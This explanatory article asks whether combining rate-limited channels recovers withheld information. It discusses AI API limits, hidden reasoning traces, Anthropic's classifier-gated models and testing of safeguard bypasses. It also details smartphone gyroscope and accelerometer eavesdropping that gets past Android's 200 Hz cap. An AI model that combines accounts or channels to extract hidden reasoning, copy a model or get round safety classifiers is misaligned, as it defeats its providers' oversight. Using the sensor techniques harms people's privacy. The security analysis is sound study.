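# Rate limits on frontier AI models and whether combined access restores what they withhold

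## What a rate limit counts and what it withholds

A rate limit caps how much of a service one customer can use in a given time. The companies that run the most capable AI models limit nearly all their customers this way. They also withhold some things entirely: parts of what a model writes, answers to certain requests, and in a few cases whole models. Most of these restrictions apply to one customer, or one way of reaching the model, at a time. Whether someone can recover what is withheld by using several ways at once depends largely on what kind of thing the provider is withholding.

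### Accounts, endpoints and token buckets

Most heavy use of AI models goes through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends text to an address on the provider's servers, called an endpoint, and gets text back. Providers run different endpoints for different jobs, such as answering one question straight away or working through a large batch over several hours. The customer opens an account, which is billed for the use, and receives a key, a long password that the program attaches to every request. Providers usually call a company's account an organisation and let its administrators divide it into projects or workspaces. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) often sell the same models. A channel is any route that a provider meters separately, whether an account, an endpoint or a platform. A per-channel limit is a cap on one channel that applies regardless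 of use on the others.

The API for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, enforces its limits with a rule called the token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company's guide for developers. Picture a bucket that holds at most B credits and gains r credits a second until it is full. Each request uses up one credit, and a request that arrives when the bucket is empty gets an error message. (The credits are the "tokens" in the rule's name. Everywhere else in AI, a token is a word or fragment of a word, the unit in which models read and write.)

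Suppose B is 10 and r is 1. A customer who has sent nothing for a while can send ten requests at once, and after that one a second. At most B + rT requests can get through in T seconds, which is 70 in a minute and 3,610 in an hour. The continuous refill prevents a burst that a counter reset every minute would allow, in which a customer sends 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. Anthropic warns developers that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, so a short burst can fail even when the minute's total is low.

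If the same person has two accounts, each has an independent bucket, so the combined ceiling for a minute is 140. With k accounts, it is k(B + rT).

### What the providers meter

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all limit requests, tokens and spending. They differ in the time periods they use and in whose usage they add together.

| Provider | What it counts | Whose use it adds together | Limit on spending |
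|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, for each model or group of models | The organisation's | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month on the standard tiers |
| OpenAI | Requests and tokens, per minute or per day; images or audio for some models | The organisation's and the project's | An approved monthly amount for each organisation |
| Google (July 2026) | Requests per minute and per day, input tokens per minute | The project's | $10 or $200 per ten minutes on the paid tiers |

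None of these limits is set per person. OpenAI says it does not set limits per user, and Google says its limits apply to each project rather than to each key, so creating more keys does not raise a customer's limits. A hundred employees of one firm therefore share one allowance, while one person with two organisations has two allowances.

A single account also has several separate limits. At Anthropic, four versions of the model Opus 4 share one limit, while Opus 5, Opus 5.5, batch jobs and a faster mode of service each have their own. A customer on the lowest standard tier can draw 100,000 output tokens a minute from Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model for technical work, and another 400,000 from Opus 5.5. Customers can also send a model more input than its stated limit, because text stored from an earlier request does not count towards it. If four-fifths of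 a customer's input is stored text, the customer can send 10 million tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million.

Cloud platforms complicate rate limits further. According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, Anthropic manages the limits on Claude Platform on AWS and uses the same schedule there as on its own API. However, the entry-level limits on that platform apply to each workspace, while Anthropic's own guide describes them as applying to the organisation. Even when the limits are equal, two platforms together allow twice as much use as one unless somebody adds up the use across both. According to Google's *Rate limits and quotas*, developers who reach Gemini models through Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps, get limits that depend on which Gemini service they have chosen. They can also set limits for each of their own users, which Google's own limits do not do.

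Much of this looks odd as security because it was designed for other purposes. OpenAI gives three reasons for its limits: to stop anyone from flooding the API and disrupting the service, to keep one heavy customer from slowing it for everyone else, and to manage the load on its servers. Google cites fair use, abuse prevention and performance, and says its spending limits protect customers from unexpected charges. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict how fast a customer's traffic can grow, even when the total is within bounds, which makes more sense as a way to protect servers than to protect secrets. Customers can also buy more volume easily, which a company would be unlikely to allow if it thought volume was dangerous in itself. For example, a Google customer qualified for the second paid tier by spending $100 and waiting three days.

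Security is a minor reason for rate limits. Anthropic cites misuse as well as capacity as a reason for its limits, and it may give new organisations lower limits, partly to prevent fraud. But none of the stated reasons concerns how much a customer could work out by combining many answers.

### Volume, detail and capability

Volume of use is the simplest thing for a provider to withhold and for a user to recover. An operator with ten accounts gets ten times the allowance, as long as the provider doesn't notice that the accounts are linked. Volume can matter in its own right because a developer can train a rival model on a large enough collection of a model's answers. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to do this with Claude.

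A larger allowance does not restore detail withheld from the output. A language model writes by calculating, at each step, a probability for every token that could come next, and then picking one. A provider can return all of these probabilities, only the highest few, or just the finished text. The full list contains much more information about the model than the one token it picked.

Recent models also produce a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out an answer. OpenAI does not show the trace through its API, although customers pay the ordinary output price for it and can see its length, which ranges from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Anthropic never returns the raw trace either. Customers can get a summary written by a separate model, but the newest models return an empty field by default, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. The customer's program does receive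 the complete trace in encrypted form, and has to send it back unchanged so that the model can pick up its earlier reasoning. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may lead to a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists such requests as a separate category, for which the company does not recommend another model to try.

The third thing a provider can withhold is capability, meaning help that only a stronger or less guarded model gives. The simplest way to withhold it is to offer the model only to selected customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company offered the model to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical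 software. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. These customers could use the model through four platforms (Anthropic's API and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft), so Anthropic restricted who could use it but hardly restricted how they reached it.

Two months later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic tried a finer-grained approach, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable's traffic is monitored by classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model itself. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests, and the user is told. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for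 general use* (2026) added that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests passed to it.

In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking tasks, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. But in those tests Fable blocked flagged requests outright, and no one tried to get round the safeguards. The tests therefore don't measure what a user could still get from Opus 4.8 when flagged requests are routed to it. A public bounty programme found no universal method of getting round the safeguards in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks ruling out such methods is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale, and it keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

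Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are again one model, and organisations can apply for the Mythos version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In most of Anthropic's applications, flagged cybersecurity requests now go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. Outside the guarded subjects, the public version performs almost as well as Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks carried out by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

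Metering does serve security here, in a small way. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses, including those it flags for biology or for extracting the model's reasoning, and says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. Refused requests also count towards the customer's rate limit, so repeated probing uses up their allowance.

### Why two caps do not add up to one

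Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, shows why it may not be enough for a provider to ensure that each channel reveals little.

Let S be the secret and Y whatever a channel returns. The entropy H(S) measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about S at the start. For a digit from 0 to 9, with all ten equally likely, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. H(S|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer has seen Y. The difference between them is the mutual information,

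I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y),

which is how much Y tells the observer about S. A provider with two channels might hold I(S;Y₁) below one cap and I(S;Y₂) below another. It does not follow that I(S;Y₁,Y₂), the information in both outputs taken together, stays below the sum of the caps. It can be as large as H(S), the whole secret, even when both caps are zero.

Two channels can together reveal a secret that neither reveals anything about alone. Let the secret S be a randomly chosen digit, say 7, and draw another random digit R, say 9. The first channel returns R. The second returns S − R, adding 10 if the result is negative, which gives 8. An observer who sees only the 9 learns nothing about S, because R was drawn independently of it. An observer who sees only the 8 also learns nothing, because for each possible secret exactly one value of R would have produced an 8, and all ten values of R were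 equally likely. An observer who sees both can add them to get 17 and subtract 10 to recover the 7. In symbols, I(S;Y₁) = 0 and I(S;Y₂) = 0, while I(S;Y₁,Y₂) is 3.32 bits. Cryptographers use this technique, called secret sharing, with any number of shares, and a person who holds all but one of them still knows nothing about the secret.

The chain rule for mutual information locates the gap:

I(S;Y₁,Y₂) = I(S;Y₁) + I(S;Y₂|Y₁).

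The last term measures how much an observer who already has the first output learns about S from the second. A per-channel limit controls I(S;Y₂), which measures how much an observer learns from the second output alone. In the example, I(S;Y₂) is zero, but an observer who has the first output learns 3.32 bits from the second.

Combining channels can also gain nothing. If both channels reveal only whether the digit is odd or even, each gives one bit, and the two together still give one bit. In the intermediate case, the amounts add. If one channel reveals whether the digit is odd or even and the other reveals the remainder after division by 5, they give 1 bit and 2.32 bits separately, and the full 3.32 bits together. Two channels can therefore act as copies, separate pieces or shares, and we can't tell which from the caps on each.

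However access is combined, an answer cannot carry more information than its length allows, but that limit is very high. If a model picks each token from about 100,000 possibilities, a token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 128-bit encryption key would fit into eight tokens. An allowance of 100,000 output tokens a minute permits up to about 1.7 million bits a minute.

This way of stating the problem fits withheld detail well, because a hidden reasoning trace is a definite text and one can ask how much of it the visible outputs reveal. It fits capability less well. A flaw in a published program is already in the code, so it isn't hidden from an observer with unlimited time. The restricted model does the work of finding the flaw, and mutual information doesn't measure that work. For capability, the more useful measure is how often the available models, used together, complete the task.

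AI providers also don't divide their secrets into neat shares. One has to measure whether the channels they offer act like copies, pieces or shares, as researchers did with two motion sensors in a phone, each limited to 200 readings a second.

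## How two phone sensors together got past a 200 Hz limit

Most smartphones contain an accelerometer, which measures changes in the phone's speed along three axes, and a gyroscope, which measures how it turns. Both sensors also pick up vibrations from the phone's own loudspeaker, so an app that reads them often enough can work out some of the words being played, even without permission to use the microphone. Google responded in 2021 by limiting how often an app can read each sensor. In 2024, researchers partly got around that limit by combining readings from two sensors, each taken at a rate within the limit.

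### Why Android limits its motion sensors

When a phone plays a voice message aloud, vibrations from the loudspeaker travel through the casing and circuit board to the motion sensors. The pitch of a man's voice is typically 85 to 180 vibrations a second (Hz), and a woman's is 165 to 255 Hz. An app that reads a sensor at a steady rate can directly capture vibrations only up to half that rate. At 200 readings a second, it can capture vibrations up to 100 Hz, which is below the pitch of most voices. At 500 readings a second, the limit rises to 250 Hz.

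Researchers long considered the threat of eavesdropping through a phone's accelerometer small. *Learning-based Practical Smartphone Eavesdropping with Built-in Accelerometer* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) noted this view and was one of the studies that changed it. *I Spy You* (Zhang, Liu and Gowda, 2023) later reported recognizing 53.3% to 59.9% of words correctly in continuous speech from 500 readings a second, using vocabularies of 2,000 to 10,000 words.

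Android 12 introduced the limit. According to Android Developers, Google's documentation for app developers, an app that targets Android 12 or later can take at most 200 readings a second from the accelerometer, the gyroscope or the magnetic-field sensor. Google says the limit is meant to protect "potentially sensitive information about users". It doesn't mention speech, but researchers in this field generally treat eavesdropping as the threat the limit is meant to prevent.

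An app that needs faster readings has to declare a permission. Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *From Profiling to Parameterization* that this is a weak barrier, because Android classes the permission as "normal" and grants it without asking the user. Using fast accelerometer readings, they got an average of 46.3% of words right on phones that were new to their system.

Eavesdropping became harder but remained possible for apps that stay under the cap. In *StealthyIMU*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2023) tried to extract private details, such as a city or a contact's name, from a voice assistant's spoken replies. On a Samsung S8, they got at least one detail wrong in 13.39% of replies at 400 readings a second, 62.69% at 200 and 84.01% at 100.

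Single digits are easier to recognise. The InertiEAR team's *Vulnerability Report* (2021) describes a system that recognised 78.8% of spoken digits at 200 readings a second and 49.2% at 40, where guessing would get 10%. Vibrations too fast for the sampling rate appear in the readings as slower ones, much as a fast-spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. The accelerometer in a Huawei P40 responds to sound up to 6,000 Hz, so its readings pick up a good deal of speech this way.

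### Copies, matched readings and offset readings

In *Glitch in Time*, Najeeb, Rafay and colleagues (2024) set out to recover the readings that the 200 Hz limit removes. They developed their method, STAG, after two failures.

They first requested the accelerometer twice from the same app, with a short delay between the requests, hoping that the two sets of readings would be taken at different moments. The two sets were identical, down to the timestamps, because Android reads the physical sensor once and sends the same data in response to every request. In terms of the chain rule, an observer who already has the first set learns nothing from the second.

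Next they paired the accelerometer with the gyroscope, again with a delay. The two instruments are usually in one chip, and the phone's software gave their readings the same timestamps, so the app still had a measurement only every 5 milliseconds. A 200 Hz vibration completes a full cycle in that time, so every reading falls at the same point in the cycle and the vibration looks like no movement.

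Najeeb and colleagues counted this attempt as a failure too, but they judged it by the timestamps and didn't measure how well it recognised speech. A gyroscope measures a different motion from an accelerometer and has its own noise, so it could help even when both sensors take readings at the same time. Their later results suggest that it does. In their tests, InertiEAR, which uses synchronised readings from both sensors, made far fewer errors than a method that uses only the accelerometer.

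In the arrangement that worked, each gyroscope reading came about 2.5 milliseconds after an accelerometer reading, halfway to the next one. If the accelerometer gives readings at 0, 5 and 10 milliseconds, the gyroscope gives them at 2.5, 7.5 and 12.5. Each sensor stays within the 200 Hz cap, but the app gets a measurement every 2.5 milliseconds, or 400 a second.

However, the extra measurements came from the gyroscope, and the researchers needed accelerometer readings at those times, such as at 2.5 milliseconds. They could estimate these from the gyroscope readings because a phone that jolts along the axis through its screen also tips slightly around the other two axes. STAG learns this relationship from examples, using a statistical model built from many small decision trees. It also estimates each missing reading by fitting a smooth curve through the accelerometer readings on either side,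 then combines the two estimates.

The estimates are rough. Najeeb and colleagues measured them with R-squared, defined as

R² = 1 − Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x is the true value of a missing reading, x̂ is the estimate and x̄ is the average of the true values. A perfect estimate scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. STAG scored 0.58, so 42% of the variation in the missing readings remained unexplained. The typical error was about 0.65 of a standard deviation, the square root of 0.42. Half of the combined signal consists of real measurements, which brings the unexplained share of the whole down to about 21%. An "effective 400 Hz" signal of this kind is therefore worth less than 400 real accelerometer readings a second.

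The researchers didn't test rates above 400 readings a second because two sensors, each taking 200 readings a second, supply only 400 separate measurements in that time. They argue that a higher rate would repeat or interpolate data they already had.

The method also depends on the phone. Najeeb and colleagues tested six models and scored how far the gyroscope readings fell from the ideal midpoint, with 0% for a perfect offset and 100% when the two sensors' readings coincide. They lowered the score from about 98% to under 1% on the Samsung Galaxy A33 and M31, and from 51% to 23% on the Google Pixel 5, just inside the 25% that the method tolerates. The Redmi Note 12 and Galaxy A73 stayed at 100%. The OnePlus 6T's readings were already almost exactly at the midpoint, so its two capped sensors interleaved by default.

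### How much the offset gained

Najeeb and colleagues compared STAG with the two earlier systems on data at 200 readings a second per sensor. Their main measure was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. They also counted errors in the private details of each reply.

| Method | Sensors | Word error | Details wrong | Replies with any detail wrong |
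|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthyIMU | Accelerometer only | 78.75% | 83.7% | 99.68% |
| InertiEAR | Accelerometer and gyroscope, in step | 24.44% | 42% | 84.94% |
| STAG | Accelerometer and gyroscope, offset | 13.02% | 21% | 42.83% |

The abstract of *Glitch in Time* reports an 83.4% reduction in word error, but that is relative to StealthyIMU, the weaker of the two systems: (78.75 − 13.02) / 78.75 is about 83%. Elsewhere the paper gives 86%, which its table doesn't support. Against InertiEAR, the reduction is (24.44 − 13.02) / 24.44, or about 47%, and the other two measures also fall by about half. This is a substantial gain, and a fairer estimate of what the offset might contribute, because InertiEAR already used both sensors.

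StealthyIMU also did unusually badly in this comparison. Sun and colleagues had reported errors in 62.69% of replies at 200 readings a second, but Najeeb and colleagues got 99.68% when they ran the system themselves. STAG's 42.83% is a much smaller improvement over the original figure, and it is well above the 13.39% that Sun and colleagues achieved with 400 real readings a second. The two teams used different recordings, so the comparison is loose, but these figures suggest that STAG recovered about two-fifths of the accuracy that the cap had removed, which is consistent with an R-squared of 0.58.

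We can't credit even the 47% entirely to the offset. InertiEAR and STAG differ in more than timing. InertiEAR was built to recognise separate digits and letters, but this test used whole sentences. Najeeb and colleagues also didn't report the word error of a version of STAG that fills the gaps with the smooth curve alone. A curve drawn through one sensor's readings contains no new information about the speech, though it may put the data in a form that a recogniser handles better. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the second sensor.

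The test conditions also favoured the method. The researchers recorded both sensors at 400 or more readings a second, then split the recordings into odd and even samples. They gave STAG the odd accelerometer samples and the even gyroscope samples, and checked its estimates against the even accelerometer samples. This is a sensible way to measure the accuracy of the estimates, but it guarantees that the gyroscope samples fall exactly midway between the accelerometer samples, which may not happen on a phone in normal use under the 200 Hz limit.

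The test speech also had little variety. For the new recordings, a phone in a soundproof room played driving directions between more than 100 US cities and landmarks in a synthetic Google voice. The rest came from StealthyIMU's collection of assistant replies, which also use a small set of synthetic voices and follow fixed patterns. STAG's word error rose from 13.02% to 38.02% when someone held the phone, and reached 67.58% in a moving car. The InertiEAR team had reported recognising 72.9% of digits on a handheld phone, but Najeeb and colleagues give no word error for InertiEAR on their own sentences in these conditions, so it is unknown how much the offset helps in everyday use.

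Najeeb and colleagues also demonstrated the whole attack on a dozen requests to a voice assistant, and STAG identified the private detail in seven. Its mistakes were often plausible answers of the right type, such as "Memphis" for "San Antonio" and "General Motors" for "General Electric". The system had learned which kind of word was likely, and needed the vibrations mainly to choose among the candidates.

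### An uncapped route to the same gyroscope

Two years later, the researchers who had studied fast accelerometer readings found a simpler way past the cap. A phone's camera corrects for shaky hands by reading the gyroscope hundreds of times a second. On many Android phones, the camera software passes those readings to apps along with the pictures. Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Your Camera Can Hear You*, examined this data on 50 phones from ten manufacturers. Camera2, the Android interface apps use to control the camera, exposed gyroscope readings on 37 of them. Eleven of those phones supplied 100 readings a second or fewer, but the other 26 exceeded the 200 Hz cap, with 20 supplying 400–500 a second and six recent models supplying 800–1,000.

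An app can get this data only if it has camera permission and the camera is running. It doesn't need permission to use the microphone or to read motion sensors at a high rate. On the four high-rate phones that have Android's privacy switches, turning off the microphone limited the ordinary sensor interface to about 200 readings a second but left the camera's gyroscope data at full speed. Turning off the camera blanked the picture but didn't stop the gyroscope data.

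The ordinary interface and the camera interface give access to the same gyroscope. Ji and colleagues recorded from both at once in 12 sessions on the six fastest phones. Every reading from the ordinary interface matched the timing of one from the camera interface to within 100 nanoseconds, and the values agreed almost perfectly after conversion to the same units (R² above 0.9993). The ordinary stream contained only some of the camera stream's readings, so adding it to the camera stream provides nothing new.

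An app that uses STAG needs both sensors, because each capped stream lacks readings that the other supplies, whereas an app that uses the camera interface needs only that interface. Both get past the 200 Hz limit, but only STAG is evidence that fusion works. The same distinction applies to AI models. A customer who recovers hidden detail by combining answers from two restricted endpoints is using fusion. If one cloud platform returns detail that the provider hides everywhere else, the customer has found a gap in the restrictions and can ignore the other channels.

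Using one channel can also loosen the limit on another. On five of the six fastest phones, when one app opened the camera, a second app with no special permission began to receive 400–500 readings a second through the ordinary interface, instead of 200. The phone had switched its single gyroscope to a faster setting, and the software failed to slow the data back down for the second app. That app therefore exceeded the limit without combining data from two channels.

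### Why the two studies disagree about 200 Hz

Ji and colleagues also measured how much speech each rate reveals. They played 816 audiobook passages from 16 speakers through each of the six fastest phones and recorded the gyroscope through the camera interface. To get lower rates, they kept only every second or every fifth reading. They trained a separate recogniser for each rate. Word accuracy here is 100% minus the word error rate, or zero if the error rate exceeds 100%.

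| Readings per second | Average word accuracy |
|---|---|
| 800–1,000 | 52.1% |
| 400–499 | 32.4% |
| 160–200 | 2.3% |

The authors conclude that enforcing the 200 Hz cap on the camera interface would prevent it from being used to transcribe continuous speech. Yet STAG had a word error of 13.02%, or about 87% word accuracy, using two sensors that each stayed within the cap. InertiEAR, which used no offset, still reached about 76% in the same test. Both results would seem impossible if 200 readings a second revealed almost nothing.

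The studies involved very different tasks. Ji and colleagues used open-ended speech by human readers whom the recogniser had never heard. Najeeb and colleagues used synthetic voices speaking set phrases, so much of each sentence was predictable. When an assistant reports the weather in one of the 120 cities in StealthyIMU's list, identifying the city takes at most log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits. For one passage on one phone, Ji and colleagues estimated that the gyroscope could carry up to 354 bits a second at the capped rate and 1,370 at the full rate. Even the lower figure is far more than a city name requires, but it is a theoretical maximum, and a recogniser transcribing an audiobook has no short list of answers to match the blurred signal against.

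The systems also used different training data. Najeeb and colleagues trained and tested STAG on separate parts of the same collection of recordings, so it could learn how that speech sounds through those sensors. Ji and colleagues trained their recogniser only on simulated vibrations because they wanted it to work on a phone nobody had recorded in advance. That test is harder and more realistic for an attack on strangers.

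The sensors and phones also differed. STAG relies mainly on the accelerometer, which responds more strongly to the loudspeaker than the gyroscope does, while the camera interface supplies only gyroscope data. The camera tests used six phone models from 2025 and 2026, none of which Najeeb and colleagues tested. How firmly a phone's casing connects the loudspeaker to the sensor can matter more than the sampling rate. A Redmi phone at 799 readings a second gave 55.3% word accuracy, while a Vivo phone at 959 gave 45.0%.

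The 2.3% figure shows that one capped gyroscope reveals very little of an unfamiliar speaker's free speech on an unfamiliar phone, but not that two capped sensors are safe when the speech is predictable. Nobody has yet run STAG on the audiobook test, which would show whether its offset readings help when the recogniser can't rely on familiar phrases.

The two routes also need different fixes. Ji and colleagues recommend that phone makers keep the gyroscope data inside the camera software, or apply the 200 Hz cap and the privacy switches to it. Either change would close the camera route but wouldn't stop STAG, because both of its streams already obey the cap. Najeeb and colleagues suggest countering STAG by requiring the user's permission for motion data at any rate, adding noise to the readings, or changing the hardware. Android could also cap each sensor at 100 readings a second, which would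 bring their combined total back to 200, but every game that uses only one of them would then get half as many readings as it does now.

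## When combining limited channels recovers a signal

STAG gained from its second sensor because both sensors responded to the same vibrations and took readings at different moments. Mathematicians and engineers worked out general conditions for this kind of gain long before smartphones existed. Their results cover readings that are too infrequent or too noisy, and messages that are too short. Each result rests on assumptions, and several of these assumptions do not hold for language models.

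### Readings that are too far apart

Any sound wave is a sum of pure tones. If none of the tones has a frequency above W, then 2W evenly spaced readings a second determine the whole wave, including its values between readings. For example, a wave with no tones above 200 Hz needs 400 readings a second. Engineers call 2W the Nyquist rate. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, proved this result and explained informally that such a wave can't change much in less than half a cycle of its highest tone.

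At lower rates, different waves can produce identical readings. For example, tones of 30 and 170 Hz that both start at their peaks give the same readings when measured 200 times a second. Between readings, the 30 Hz tone completes 0.15 of a cycle and the 170 Hz tone completes 0.85. On a circle, going 0.85 of the way round from the top ends at the same point as going 0.15 backwards, which is at the same height as going 0.15 forwards.

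Suppose a wave contains a 30 Hz tone with strength a = 3 and a 170 Hz tone with strength b = 1. Channel A, which takes a reading every 5 milliseconds, returns what looks like a single 30 Hz tone of strength a + b = 4. That result is equally consistent with strengths of 2 and 2, or 4 and 0. Channel B takes its readings halfway between channel A's, when the two tones have opposite signs, so it returns what looks like a 30 Hz tone of strength a − b = 2. Adding the two results and halving gives a = 3, and subtracting them and halving gives b = 1. If channel B took its readings at the same moments as channel A, it would also return 4, as would any further copies.

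The same idea works for more than two channels and for channels that differ in something other than timing. Papoulis (1977), in *Generalized sampling expansion*, showed that if a signal passes through m linear systems and each output is sampled at 1/m of the Nyquist rate, the samples together determine the signal. A system is linear if its response to two signals added together is the sum of its responses to each. Delaying a signal, muffling its high notes with a filter and taking its slope are all linear operations. Shannon had already pointed out that a signal's value and slope at every other sampling point are enough to determine it.

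The m systems have to differ in the right way. Sampling at 1/m of the Nyquist rate makes m frequencies look alike in each channel, as 30 and 170 Hz did above, so m channels supply m equations in m unknowns. The equations have a unique solution only if their determinant, a number computed from the coefficients, isn't zero. *Sampling low-spectrum signals on graphs via cluster-concentrated modes* (2021) restates J. L. Brown's condition that the determinant must stay above some fixed positive amount at every frequency. For two channels that each take a reading every T seconds, offset by d, the determinant has size 2 sin(πd/T). It is zero when the channels coincide and reaches its maximum of 2 when one channel's readings fall halfway between the other's.

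A small determinant also magnifies noise. In the two-channel case, the noise variance of the recovered tones is proportional to 1/sin²(πd/T), so an offset of a tenth of the interval gives more than ten times the variance of an offset of half. Shannon warned that bunched samples must be very accurate. Small departures from the midpoint add little noise, however. Najeeb and colleagues found that STAG could tolerate an offset 25% away from ideal, which raises the noise variance by only 17%.

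Two channels can measure different things and still miss the same signal. Suppose channel A measures a wave's value every 5 milliseconds and channel B measures its slope halfway between those readings. If a 100 Hz tone crosses zero at each of channel A's readings, it is at a peak or trough at each of channel B's, where its slope is zero. Both channels then return only zeros, however loud the tone is. If channel B instead measured the slope at the same moments as channel A measures the value, the two together would detect the tone.

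This complicates the account of STAG as a simple doubling of the sampling rate. By Papoulis's theorem, two sensors that respond differently enough to the vibrations don't need an offset between their readings. If a phone moved as a rigid body turning about a fixed axis, its acceleration would be proportional to the rate of change of its turning speed. The accelerometer and gyroscope would then form a slope-and-value pair, for which simultaneous readings work, but taking one sensor's readings halfway between the other's leaves a blind spot at 100 Hz. Real phones flex, so only measurement can show which offset is best, but this relationship may help explain why InertiEAR did fairly well with simultaneous readings.

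STAG collects as many readings as the theorem requires, since each of its two channels supplies half of the 400 a second needed for vibrations up to 200 Hz. But a phone also vibrates faster than 200 Hz, which the theorem doesn't allow for, and these faster vibrations contaminate the readings. The theorem also assumes that the engineer knows exactly how each system responds, whereas STAG learned an approximate relationship between its sensors from examples. PitchIn, an earlier eavesdropping system that Najeeb and colleagues describe, fits the theorem more closely because it pools slow readings from several nearby devices of the same kind.

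Recovery is harder when sensors pick up more than one signal. Seidner and Feder, in *Vector Sampling Expansion*, extended Papoulis's theorem to N signals that reach M outputs, each sampled at N/M of the Nyquist rate. With two outputs, one signal can be recovered by sampling each output at half the Nyquist rate, but two unrelated signals require the full rate at each output, so the second output doesn't lower the required rate. They also found that equal rates work only when M is a multiple of N, so three outputs sampled at two-thirds of the Nyquist rate can't recover two signals.

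No real signal meets the frequency condition exactly, because a wave that starts and stops must contain some energy at arbitrarily high frequencies. Unser and Zerubia therefore give up exact recovery in *A Generalized Sampling Theory Without Band-Limiting Constraints* (1998). They look for a signal that would produce the same readings if measured again, though it need not be the true one. They mention electron microscopy as an application. A single image loses some spatial frequencies entirely, and researchers can fill these in by combining images taken at different focus settings.

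### Readings that are noisy

Often the channels give enough readings but each is unreliable. Suppose n sources each estimate the same quantity, every estimate has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two sources have correlation r. When we average the estimates, the variance of the result is a sum of n terms of size s² and n(n − 1) terms of size r·s², all divided by n²:

variance = s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n = r·s² + (1 − r)s²/n.

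For r between 0 and 1, we can think of each error as the sum of a part common to all the sources, with variance r·s², and a part specific to its source, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging shrinks the source-specific part towards zero but leaves the common part unchanged, so the variance of the average never falls below r·s².

The effective number of sources is how many independent sources would give an average with the same variance:

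effective number = n/[1 + (n − 1)r].

As n grows, this approaches 1/r.

| Sources | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied bounds of this kind and called them "remarkably low". Even with a correlation of 0.1, 100 sources provide only about as much information as nine independent ones.

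AI researchers now apply the formula to panels of models that grade other models' work. *RoPoLL* (2026) derives it for averaged scores and concludes that adding judges beyond about 1/r gains almost nothing. That conclusion is too strong, because a panel of 1/r judges reaches only a little over half of the maximum effective number. With a correlation of r = 0.3, three judges count as 1.9 independent ones, and adding seven more raises that to 2.7.

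The effective number describes the variance of an average, not how often a majority vote is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn of this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where ten AI judges have an effective number of about 3.5. For example, suppose three judges answer 100 questions, each gets 20 wrong, and any two share 8 wrong answers. The correlation between their errors is (0.08 − 0.2²)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25, so their effective number is two. If all three miss the same 8 questions, the majority is wrong on 8. If each pair misses a different 8, the majority is wrong on 24, which is more than the 20 each judge gets wrong alone.

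When some sources are more precise than others, a plain average wastes information. Let two sources have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the smaller, and let r be the correlation between their errors. Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, derives the weights that minimise the variance. The weight on the noisier source is

w₂ = (s₁² − r·s₁s₂)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂),

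the weight on the more precise source is 1 − w₂, and the variance of the combined estimate is

s₁²s₂²(1 − r²)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂).

When two sources have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the more precise one has a variance of 1 on its own. The table shows the result of adding the noisier one.

| Correlation | Weight on the precise source | Weight on the noisy source | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|
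| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 0.54 |

At a correlation of 0.5 the noisy source is useless, which fits the idea that shared errors make extra sources redundant. At 0.9 it is more useful than an independent source would be, because its error is mostly an enlarged copy of the precise source's error. The gap between the two readings therefore indicates roughly how far off both are. If the true value is 10 and the sources read 11 and 12, the combined estimate is 1.57 × 11 − 0.57 × 12, or about 10.4, which is below both readings and closer to the true value.

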